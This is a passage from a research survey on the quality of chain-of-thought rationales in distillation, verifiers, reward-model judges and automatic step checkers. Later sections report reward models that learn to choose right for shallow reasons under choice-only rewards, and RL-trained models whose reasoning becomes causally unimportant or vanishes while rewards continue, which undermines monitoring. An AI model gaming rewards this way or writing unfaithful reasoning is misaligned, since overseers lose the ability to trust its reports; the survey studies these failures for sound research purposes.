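| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | **45.6** |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | **82.9** | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | **26.3** | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | **33.7** | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | **97.9** | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | **96.5** | 94.4 | 86.2 |

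Training on incorrect rationales gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven rows, and one of those differences, for Qwen on bAbI, is three questions out of 376. Correct rationales did better in the other four rows, by between 3 and 8 points. On CoTemp QA, a larger student showed the opposite order from the small ones. These results are good evidence against both a general rule that correct rationales give better answers and a rule that correctness doesn't matter.

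In five of the seven rows, students trained without any rationale did better than students trained on correct ones. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, also found that adding rationales to training data sometimes lowers performance, and that the effect depends on the task's difficulty. A study that compares only correct and incorrect rationales can therefore miss the possibility that students would do as well or better with none. Yu and colleagues' comparison has this gap because it includes the untrained models but no students trained on answers alone.

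### Why text written toward the answer does more harm

Training on rationales with wrong final answers lowered the mathematics scores of Yu and colleagues' student models by about one point on average. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answer-conditioned rationales that all had right answers, yet its MATH-500 score fell by 16 points. The correctness of the final answer can't explain both results.

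One possible explanation is that the incorrect solutions still show a real search. A teacher that doesn't know the answer has to choose a method and work forward from the problem, and a student can still learn from most of that work even if it contains a mistake. A teacher that argues toward a known answer can skip the work, and Lee and colleagues describe such rationales as encoding a "search-free policy". The idea that incorrect solutions avoid the damage because they contain a search is an inference from separate experiments, and neither study tested it.

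The students' starting points account for some of the contrast. Yu and colleagues' students began at 7 to 20 percent, so almost any orderly solution could help them, while Qwen3-8B began at 95 percent and could hardly improve. But answer-conditioned rationales also did worse with Lee and colleagues' distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rose from 79.6 to 89.7 percent after training on answer-blind rationales and only to 82.4 percent after training on answer-conditioned ones. Training on answer-conditioned rationales can therefore improve a model, but much less than training on answer-blind ones.

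If the explanation is right, "search" also has to mean something fairly modest, since working forward from the problem must be enough for a student to benefit, even without many examples of backtracking. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher ran without extended reasoning and wrote about 1,300 tokens per solution. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became prominent only when the researchers turned extended reasoning on, which raised the average to about 9,100 tokens.

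The swapped maze traces don't fit this explanation, because they contain no search of the maze in question. A broader version would cover them: a student can produce an unrelated trace at test time without knowing the answer, which it can't do with reasoning that depended on the answer. That would explain why swapped traces can be harmless, but not why they helped so much in mazes. Neither version explains the damage from completely flawed solutions or deliberately inserted errors, so the density of errors seems to be a separate problem from dependence on the answer.

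The obvious experiment combines the two studies:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees only the problem | In both studies | Yu and colleagues |
| Teacher argues toward a given answer | Lee and colleagues | In neither study |

For each problem, researchers would collect one right and one wrong solution that the same teacher wrote without being shown an answer. They would then show the teacher each solution's final answer separately and ask for reasoning that leads to it. This would produce four training sets, matched on problems and text length, and a separate copy of one student would train on each. People would also need to count the wrong steps in a sample from each set, because reasoning toward a false answer may contain more errors as well as less search.

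If the search explanation is right, the two students trained on answer-blind text should score about the same, and both should score much higher than the other two. If wrong answers harm a student as much as text that argues toward an answer, the student trained on correct answer-blind solutions should score well above the other three.

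## Damage that answer accuracy does not show

The experiments on incorrect and irrelevant reasoning mostly scored students on their final answers, but a student can score well and still write rationales full of false claims. Researchers who also examined the reasoning found this problem in distilled students, and related problems in verifiers and in models that judge other models' responses.

### Better answers, worse steps

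Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distilled DeepSeek-V3.2 into Qwen3-8B using MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 training questions, and the researchers kept only those that ended at the right answer. They tested Qwen3-8B before and after distillation by having it answer each of 1,273 questions 64 times and taking the most common answer. Its accuracy rose from 74.7 to 84.1 percent, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

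They then audited the reasoning.

1. Take one rationale per question from each version of the model and split it into steps at its numbered points or, if it has none, at its paragraphs.
2. Give a model judge, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the options, the right answer and a single step. The judge doesn't see the rest of the rationale, so a persuasive overall argument can't influence its verdict.
3. Tell the judge to ignore tone and fluency, and to label the step's factual content as correct, erroneous or uncertain.
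4. Calculate the step error rate, leaving out the uncertain steps.

The student's step error rate rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent after distillation, although the rate in the teacher's own rationales was only 17.3 percent. On one question, the student chose the right option both before and after distillation, but the distilled version equated an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

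The rate changed partly because the distilled model wrote fewer correct steps. Its rationales were shorter, averaging 7.0 steps instead of 8.8. By the judge's counts, correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per question, while erroneous steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2.

The judge marked a step as erroneous if any claim in it was false, so longer steps were more likely to count as errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore cut both versions' rationales into pieces with a fixed number of words. The gap between the versions was then 15.2 points, averaged over questions, close to the 16.1 points for ordinary steps. With two other model judges, the gaps were about 8 points, though those judges gave no verdict on most steps.

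Two clinicians independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 each from the original model, the distilled model and the teacher, without knowing which model had written a step or how the judge had labelled it. With the sample weighted to match each model's full set of steps, both clinicians' labels put the distilled model's error rate about 13 points above the original model's (35.8 versus 22.8 percent for the first clinician, 36.6 versus 23.7 percent for the second). The clinicians gave the same label to 81.6 percent of the steps (kappa 0.56).

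The clinicians marked a smaller share of steps as false than the judge did, so the judge's figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many steps are false. The two clinicians' gaps are not fully independent evidence because both clinicians read the same steps. In a simple random sample of this size, the gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The clinicians' ratings are therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

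Answers could improve even though the steps got worse because, on many questions, a small shift in the sampled answers was enough to change the majority. Distillation turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the original model's second most common answer. The average share of samples with the right answer rose by less than 5 points, about half the gain in voting accuracy.

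### Filtering and hints

Filtering out rationales with wrong answers would not have removed the problem. On 784 questions, the audited rationales from both the original and distilled models reached the right answer, yet the step error rate was 22.1 percent for the original model and 37.5 percent for the distilled one. For example, a model can make a false statement about a wrong option and still choose the right one.

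Perhaps few of these rationales are free of errors. The distilled model's rationales had about six judged steps each, so if errors occurred independently, all six steps would be right in about 6 percent of them (0.625⁶). For the original model, with about eight judged steps, the figure would be 14 percent. Errors probably cluster on hard questions, so the real shares are likely higher, but a developer who needs rationales without false steps would still have to discard many that pass the filter.

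Some of the damage seems to come from rationales written with a hint. DeepSeek-V3.2 received the correct option only after five wrong answers in a row, and 870 of the 20,356 training rationales (4.3 percent) were written this way. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without them, the gap on 500 test questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. The hinted rationales therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gap, though the 95 percent interval runs from roughly an eighth to two fifths.

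Removing the hinted rationales also removed text about the questions the teacher found hardest, so some of the improvement may come from easier training material. The damage also depends on more than the number of hints. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, needed hints for 11.0 percent of its rationales, but its student's step error rate rose only to 41.1 percent.

Most of the gap remained without hints, so something else must explain it. The distilled model does not seem to choose an answer first and then invent a justification, because before writing any reasoning it gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the distilled model learned to write like an expert without the knowledge needed to get each claim right. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not identify the full cause.

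### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

They repeated the audit with other students and subjects. The table gives percentages, with accuracy based on one answer per question. The first five rows use samples of 500 MedQA questions.

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step error rate before | Step error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
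| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.6 | 59.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (math) | 92.4 | 92.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC (science) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The effect was smaller in the two larger Qwen models and reversed in Mistral-7B. Mistral began with the lowest accuracy and the highest step error rate, so it probably had more to learn from the teacher about the subject itself. Its improvement is less certain, though, because the judge was unsure about 15 percent of Mistral's steps after distillation.

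On ARC, the model had little room to improve, and its short explanations were closely tied to the answers. Its step error rate fell slightly when all steps were pooled but rose slightly when averaged by question. On GSM8K, the teacher's rationales had a step error rate of 8.8 percent, higher than the original model's, so the increase there could come from imitating worse rationales.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of a long rationale unchecked and the student model can imitate an expert's style. Checking a medical answer such as "option D" leaves many of the rationale's claims unchecked, whereas a wrong number in a calculation usually changes the result. The contrast between medicine and the other subjects supports this explanation, but the tests also differ in difficulty and in how well the original model performed.

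### Verifiers that recognise only the answer

Flawed rationales can also teach a verifier the wrong lesson. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara trained Llama-2 7B verifiers on StrategyQA, where only 19 percent of the right answers came with valid rationales. The negative examples were always solutions with wrong answers, but the positive ones came in three grades:

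- *Low quality:* solutions with wrong answers, in which the researchers had replaced the final answer with the right one.
- *Ordinary:* solutions with right answers, whatever their reasoning.
- *High quality:* solutions with right answers and reasoning that GPT-4 judged valid.

At test time, each verifier scored five solutions to each question. One had the right answer and valid reasoning, two had the right answer but invalid reasoning, and two had wrong answers and invalid reasoning. *Rationale accuracy* is the share of questions on which the verifier scored the one valid solution highest. *Answer accuracy* is the share on which it scored any of the three solutions with the right answer highest. Picking at random would give 20 percent for rationale accuracy and 60 percent for answer accuracy.

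The verifier trained on low-quality rationales had a rationale accuracy close to 20 percent. This makes sense because its positive and negative examples contained the same kind of bad reasoning and differed only in the final answer. Training on high-quality rationales produced a much better verifier. When Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the ordinary positives with high-quality ones, a tenth at a time, rationale accuracy rose while answer accuracy stayed roughly the same. A developer who measured only answer accuracy would have seen little reason to use the better data.

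For ordinary verifiers, the 20 percent baseline is too low. A verifier that always recognised the right answer but ignored the reasoning would choose at random among three solutions and get a rationale accuracy of 33 percent. In the main comparison, the ordinary verifier scored 30.1 percent on StrategyQA, which is no evidence that it could recognise valid reasoning. It scored 36.0 percent on DROP and 38.9 percent on ARC, slightly more than answer recognition alone can explain.

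In one case, the ordinary verifier preferred this rationale: photography and abstract art are both types of art, so photography can be abstract art. The same reasoning would also imply that photography can be sculpture.

The experiment may overstate how well the best verifier recognised validity. GPT-4 selected both the verifier's training examples and the valid solutions in the test, so the verifier may have partly learned GPT-4's preferences. The test also left out questions for which GPT-4 found no valid solution among the 20 it checked, so it provides little evidence about the hardest questions.

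### Judges that choose well for poor reasons

A *reward model* scores another model's responses during training, so that training can reinforce the better ones. Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Developers usually reward them only for choosing the response that people preferred, so good and bad reasons that lead to that choice get the same reward, as with a correctness filter.

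In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared model judges' reasons for preferring a response with those of human experts. They used GPT-5 to turn the experts' written comments on 1,000 pairs of responses into checklists of three to seven specific points. Each judge listed five reasons for its choice. Another model matched each human point to at most one of the judge's reasons and scored the match from 0 to 1. *Rationale consistency* is the total match score divided by the number of human points, averaged over the pairs.

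In one example, a user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, each within a limit of 100. The experts preferred the second response and made four points, including that the first response never named the app and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose the second response. o3 gave three of the experts' four points, for a score of 0.75, but o3-mini gave none. It praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters, without checking their length.

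Training on the choice alone made the reasons worse. The table shows rationale consistency on the main set and on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, along with the share of reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other.

| Judge | Main set | Creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for the choice only | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
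| Rewarded for the choice and the reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

The two trained judges earned nearly identical rewards for their choices during training, so the rewards did not reveal the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort that checking requires. A judge can often guess the preferred response from surface features, and in those cases finding the actual error adds little to its reward.

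The judges' reasons also mattered when Wang and colleagues used each judge as the reward model for another language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the language model scored 62.0 percent with a judge trained on choices alone and 69.1 percent with a judge also trained on reasons. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2 percent.

The rise to 0.372 is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it looks, because the training reward used the same kind of checklist as the test. On creative writing, which this training did not cover, consistency rose by only 0.014. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *Judging the Justification* that a reason can be valid without matching the human reference, or resemble the reference while depending on an unsupported claim. A low score therefore does not prove that the reasoning is bad, but the fall in consistency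 after choice-only training is harder to dismiss because one-sided praise increased sharply at the same time.

Sun and colleagues tested judges' reasons without a human checklist by editing one response to change an important fact about it. A judge whose reasons depend on the evidence should then change its assessment. One judge changed its assessment in 64.5 percent of cases before training and in 88.9 percent after training that also took the quality of its reasons into account.

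Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often judges make the right choice for reasons that do not match a reference explanation. Two of the judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, the set of human preferences from which Wang and colleagues drew their main test, but 40.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's right choices had mismatched reasons, compared with 59.0 percent for RRM-32B. When each judge served as the reward model for a copy of Qwen3-8B, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its rewards rose. The judges differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show that mismatched reasons caused the worse training result.

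Lai and colleagues found that choice-only training had less consistent effects. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the rate of mismatched reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent on HelpSteer3 and by about 9 points on two other datasets. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by about 1 point on HelpSteer3 and rose by 1 to 2 points on the other two.

Their reference explanations are silver references, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them. For two of the three sets, it was given the preferred response first, so those explanations are answer-conditioned. It also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the explanations. When tested as a judge, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest mismatch rates of all the models, between 1.6 and 5.6 percent. Agreement with its own explanations is poor evidence that it is the best judge, though it may well be. Comparisons of other models before and after training are less affected.

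### Readers, later training and monitoring

The damage matters most when someone uses the reasoning itself. A doctor or student, for example, might read a medical rationale to learn which diagnoses it excludes and why. Cautious wording would give them little warning that the distilled model had become less reliable. The model used cautious words about as often as before, and cautiously worded steps were still about 24 points more likely to be wrong than other steps, but both kinds of step had become less accurate.

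Explanations from model judges can mislead in the same way. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of model judges, annotators tried to infer a judge's verdict from its rationale. When the verdict was wrong, they inferred that same wrong verdict from 87 percent of the rationales and the correct one from only 2 percent. A person who reads such a rationale without checking the response it describes will rarely discover the mistake.

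Models trained later may learn the same errors, because filtering for correct answers would keep many of the flawed medical rationales. Jiang and colleagues did not train a second student on these rationales, so it is unclear whether errors would accumulate. The experiments with incorrect math solutions suggest that the flawed rationales might barely lower the second student's accuracy, in which case accuracy would again not reveal the problem.

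A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads a model's reasoning for mistakes or unsafe behaviour, needs a rationale that is faithful as well as valid. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested one aspect of faithfulness by cutting a rationale short after each token and forcing the model to answer. If *p*ₖ is the probability of its final answer after *k* of the *T* tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

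(1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write.

They also measured *sufficiency*. After removing the answer from the rationale, they had GPT-4o-mini answer once with the question and the rationale, and once with the rationale alone. A rationale is sufficient if the two answers match.

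They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to write reasoning first, so a monitor checking those rationales would be reading text that was hardly needed to reach the answer.

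Reinforcement learning can even eliminate a model's written reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but continued to earn rewards for the correct format. Another model's reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even when the prompt gave no dates. Two other models kept writing coherent reasoning.

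A little training on good examples before reinforcement learning can help. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first trained the model on 64 rationales from o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. But neither score measures whether the reasoning is true. The rationale that places Machu Picchu in Ecuador would probably count as sufficient, because a reader who knows only that the country is Ecuador can still work out that the ocean is the Pacific.

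## Automatic checks and how well they work

Developers who can't rely on answer accuracy or pay people to read every rationale need an automatic check. The simplest is to ask a model whether the reasoning is sound. Models judge this well when the final answer is wrong, but much less well when it is right.

### Grading bad reasoning behind a right answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset (VAIR), which has 1,001 math solutions with right answers and deliberately damaged reasoning. They damaged the solutions in four ways:

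- *Missing premises:* they deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution uses a number with no source.
- *Shuffled reasoning:* they put the steps in random order.
- *Missing reasoning:* they removed an essential step.
- *Circular reasoning:* they had Gemini 3 Flash replace the derivation with grand-sounding text that merely asserts the answer.

Nine reasoning models then graded each solution from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples for marking down such faults. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. OpenAI's o1 detected it in 25 percent of the solutions, GPT-5 in 52 percent, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83 percent. Yet every model solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems itself and marked down at least 97.4 percent of flawed solutions that also had wrong answers.

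The graders' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps. In one problem, Henry stops after 20 miles of a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 noted that the solution never used the 15 miles but assumed the writer had subtracted them "internally".

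To test whether the correct final answer was causing this leniency, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted. They raised each final answer by one, recorded the models' internal activations for the new answer, and used them to replace the original ones. Between 52 and 86 percent of the verdicts flipped, although the reasoning in the solutions was unchanged.

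Some of the flaws are fairly harmless, however, because a reader can reorder shuffled steps or subtract 15 from 40. One "circular" solution describes 20 as the number of trucks that, when doubled to give the cars, makes 60 vehicles in total. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks for the equation this implies. Sun and colleagues object that the solution never states that equation, but its wording comes close. The detection rates therefore measure how well models apply a strict rubric, and they probably overstate how often a model would accept a seriously misleading rationale.

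The researchers also recruited 195 US adults, who noticed 74.5 percent of the flaws. That was a larger share than most of the models noticed, but the participants graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones. The participants marked down 17 percent of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5 percent.

Models trained to score individual steps, called *process reward models*, did no better. Three of them, and a fourth model built to judge whole solutions, detected between 42 and 68 percent of the flaws, but only 18 to 49 percent when a step was missing. Their training may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap as it continues, so a faulty step may still get a good label, which is the same weakness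 a correctness filter has.

Models also have trouble judging rationales they wrote themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) told ten models to write answers with particular kinds of rationale, then asked each model whether its own text fitted the description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.66 for right answers with right reasons, 0.58 for right answers with wrong reasons, and −0.08 for right answers with incomplete reasons. A low score could also mean that the model failed to write the requested kind of rationale. But the result for incomplete reasons fits the VAIR finding that graders have the most trouble with missing steps.

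### Finding the first wrong step

Another way to test a checker is to have it find the error. In ProcessBench, a model reads a math problem and a step-by-step solution, then either names the earliest wrong step or declares every step correct. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for science and logic, also covers only the first error, because its developers found it hard to say whether a later step that relies on a wrong conclusion is also wrong.

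A checker can do well on ProcessBench in different ways. The table shows results from *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) for models that read the whole solution at once, tested on the benchmark's grade-school problems. The last column is the benchmark's usual summary score, the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Checker | Sound solutions accepted | First error found in flawed solutions | Harmonic mean |
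|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.5% | 45.9% | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.3% | 65.7% | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.3% | 68.6% | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% | 80.7% | 80.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly the same summary score but would produce different training sets. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rationales are flawed. Llama would keep 660 of the 700 sound ones and at most 94 flawed ones, so at least about 88 percent of the kept rationales would be sound. DeepSeek would keep 555 sound ones and at most 58 flawed ones, so at least about 91 percent would be sound. The flawed counts are upper limits because a checker that names the wrong step still rejects the rationale. DeepSeek is the better choice when rationales are plentiful, and Llama when they are scarce. If the rationales have already passed a correctness filter, the VAIR results suggest that both would miss more errors than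 this.

Checkers do much worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended math questions, and its human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. For agents that use tools, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at finding the first error was 16.8 percent lower on GAIA tasks than on the easier HotpotQA tasks, while its accuracy at judging steps in general was only 2.9 percent lower.

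Automatic checks also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Ling and colleagues tested four small recent models on PRMBench, a benchmark that groups step errors by type. Without seeing the right answer, the models found the first error in 71 to 77 percent of cases where a step was logically invalid. They found it in only 48 to 59 percent of cases in a group of subtler problems that includes missing conditions.

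One easy improvement is to hide later steps and the final answer from the judge, so they can't influence its verdict. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had models judge each step from only the question and the steps before it. On MATH problems, GPT-4o's agreement with human labels of whether a step was correct rose from 82 to 92 percent, and all seven judges improved on both datasets. GPT-4o's agreement on *coherence*, meaning whether a step follows from earlier ones, hardly changed.

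The human labels also covered relevance, or whether a step helps solve the problem. Most correct solutions were both relevant and coherent, and Do and colleagues see both qualities as signs of successful reasoning. But solutions with both qualities can still contain wrong steps. Among grade-school solutions with at least one wrong step, 52 percent of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24 percent of the others. The sample had only about 50 solutions with a wrong step. If this pattern holds generally, a flawed rationale is more likely to pass a filter for correct final answers when its steps are relevant and coherent.

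### Checking steps against a trusted solution

If a trusted solution exists, a model can check each step of a candidate solution against it. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych) gives a model the question, a reference solution and the candidate solution. For each candidate step, the model identifies the related parts of the reference, the question or the candidate's other steps, then explains whether the step is right and labels it. A step can match several reference steps, since two writers rarely divide an argument in the same places. If the reference places Machu Picchu in Peru, the model can match "Machu Picchu is in Ecuador" to that line and mark the step wrong.

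With Llama-3-8B as the checker, SPARE's labels agreed with human labels on 87.5 percent of steps in 30 GSM8K solutions and 76.2 percent in 56 MATH solutions. Labelling each step by continuing the solution from it many times was about as accurate (87.3 and 76.4 percent) but used 2.3 times as many tokens on MATH.

The two methods make different mistakes. For steps that matched a single reference step, SPARE missed 30 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 16 percent of the right ones, while the continuation method missed 15 percent and rejected 33 percent. Rejecting a step if either method marks it wrong should therefore catch more errors but also discard more right steps.

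SPARE's labels were less useful for training a separate checker. On three parts of ProcessBench, a 3-billion-parameter scorer trained on them accepted 84 to 89 percent of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 11 to 16 percent of the flawed ones. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on human labels found the first error in 30 to 48 percent of the flawed solutions. It was larger and had about six times as much training data, so label quality may account for only part of the difference.

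Rizvi and colleagues used only clean references. They expect errors in a noisy reference to affect only the steps that match it, but they haven't tested this. If the Ecuador rationale were the reference, the checker could reject the correct claim about Peru. SPARE is therefore a good way to extend a set of gold references to new solutions, but it cannot establish that a silver reference is sound.

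### Keeping the steps that rationales share

Without a reference, a developer can compare several rationales for the same question. Ling and colleagues' CRAFT method assumes that correct steps recur across attempts while mistakes vary.

1. Sample five rationales and remove steps whose vocabulary is unusual for the group.
2. Have a model turn each rationale into a graph, with steps as points and logical relations as links.
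3. Merge the graphs. Give each link a weight from 0 to 1 in each rationale, average the weights over all five (counting 0 where the link is absent), and delete links that average below 0.3.
4. Have the model write a new rationale that follows the remaining graph, so that each step comes after those it depends on.

A link that occurs in only one of the five rationales can average at most 0.2, so CRAFT always deletes it, even if it is sound. A link that occurs in two can average up to 0.4, so CRAFT may keep it even if it is false. For example, if only one rationale used Lima to connect to the Pacific, CRAFT would delete the unusual steps that appear only in that rationale, but it could keep Ecuador if two rationales mentioned it confidently.

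CRAFT gave more accurate final answers than twelve other methods in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 73.4 percent with CRAFT and 65.8 percent with the next-best method. CRAFT's rationales also scored higher on automatic measures of qualities such as grammar and consistency with the problem, though no one checked by hand whether their steps were true.

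Most of CRAFT's gain seems to come from steps other than comparing rationales, such as rewriting the solution from a graph. When the researchers ran CRAFT on a single rationale, with nothing to compare it to, accuracy fell by an average of only 2.4 points. GPT-5.4-nano scored 44.1 percent on OlympiadBench with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 58.1 percent with CRAFT on one rationale and 60.6 percent with CRAFT on five. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify errors when many rationales share the same faulty pattern.

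### Choosing the best of several rationales

A model can also choose between its own rationales. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara describe a knockout tournament called REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection). Llama-2 7B writes eight rationales that reach the right answer, then compares them in pairs for factual grounding and logical consistency. It compares each pair five times, alternating the order to reduce position bias, and the rationale that wins most of the comparisons advances. The tournament winner becomes a positive example for training a verifier.

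In the test with one valid rationale among five solutions, REPS made the verifier choose the valid one more often. The rate rose from 38.9 to 53.1 percent on ARC, from 36.0 to 40.9 percent on DROP and from 30.1 to 39.0 percent on StrategyQA. A verifier that recognised only right answers would score about 33 percent, so the gain on ARC is substantial, but the DROP and StrategyQA verifiers still have limited ability to recognise valid reasoning. Accuracy on final answers rose by at most 2.4 points.

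Comparing pairs of rationales worked better than having the model score each one separately. Separate scoring gave 45.0 percent on ARC and 30.4 percent on StrategyQA. On DROP, there was almost no difference between the two methods.

The verifier became worse at finding valid rationales as the researchers increased the number of candidates from 4 to 64 and the number of comparisons per match from 3 to 20, and the winning rationales got longer. Repeated rounds of selection amplify the model's slight bias toward longer text. Kawabata and Sugawara recommend tuning both numbers on separate validation data, which requires some rationales with trustworthy validity labels.

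A tournament also always has a winner, even if every candidate is bad. If 19 percent of rationales are valid, as in the StrategyQA audit, and validity is independent across attempts, all eight candidates would be invalid for about 19 percent of the questions (0.81⁸). The real share is probably higher, because some questions yield hardly any valid rationales. A developer could reduce this problem by requiring the winner to pass a separate check before adding it to the training data.

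### Why a second opinion may add little

CRAFT and REPS rely on a model agreeing with itself, and other pipelines use agreement between different models. As with benchmark references, such agreement is weaker evidence when the models share errors.

Suppose that half of the rationales are valid, and that a checker accepts 90 percent of the valid ones and 30 percent of the flawed ones. Of those it accepts, 75 percent are valid. A second checker with the same rates and independent errors would raise that share to 90 percent. But if the second checker misses many of the same flaws as the first, it might accept 95 percent of the valid rationales that the first accepted and 80 percent of the flawed ones. The share would then rise only to 78 percent.

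The extreme case is a model checking its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how consistent each model was between writing and checking, and how prone it was to repeating medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only ten models (*p* = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. Still, a model that has firmly learned something false will apply it both when it writes a rationale and when it checks one, so its agreement with itself is a poor reason to skip an outside check.

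### Retrieved evidence and running code

Retrieved text can correct a factual error that all the models share. For the ARC science questions, Kawabata and Sugawara gave GPT-4 the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the words of the question and its answer options, then had it judge the rationales. A paragraph that places Machu Picchu in Peru would let a checker reject the rationale that places it in Ecuador, even if the checker would otherwise make the same mistake.

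This check works only if the search finds the relevant fact. Kawabata and Sugawara searched for the question and the options, not for the rationale's claims, so the retrieved paragraphs might not cover a claim the rationale makes in passing. The checker then has to rely on its own knowledge or reject a claim that may be true. Searching separately for each claim would help, but it wouldn't catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from true facts. Errors of this kind were common in the StrategyQA audit.

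A program can check a calculation step without relying on a model's judgement. One wrong solution in Sun and colleagues' control experiments subtracts 3,000 from 18,000 and gets 12,000. A program that recomputes the subtraction will always find that mistake.

A program that checks each line separately would accept many damaged solutions in VAIR. One shuffled solution about a 52-hour television show begins by adding 22 and 11 before it has worked out either number, but the arithmetic on every line is correct. If a model translates the solution into code with named quantities and runs it in order, the first line fails because those quantities don't have values yet. But the model could hide the fault if it fills in gaps as it translates. Running the code also can't detect a correct calculation of the wrong thing, such as adding two distances when the problem requires subtracting them. For programming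 tasks, passing tests provide evidence that the code works, but they don't test the explanation that accompanies it.

### Translating reasoning into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, extend formal checking to ordinary written reasoning. VeriCoT processes a rationale one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations.
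2. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, determines whether the step follows from what came before, contradicts it, or does neither.
3. If it does neither, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tries again.
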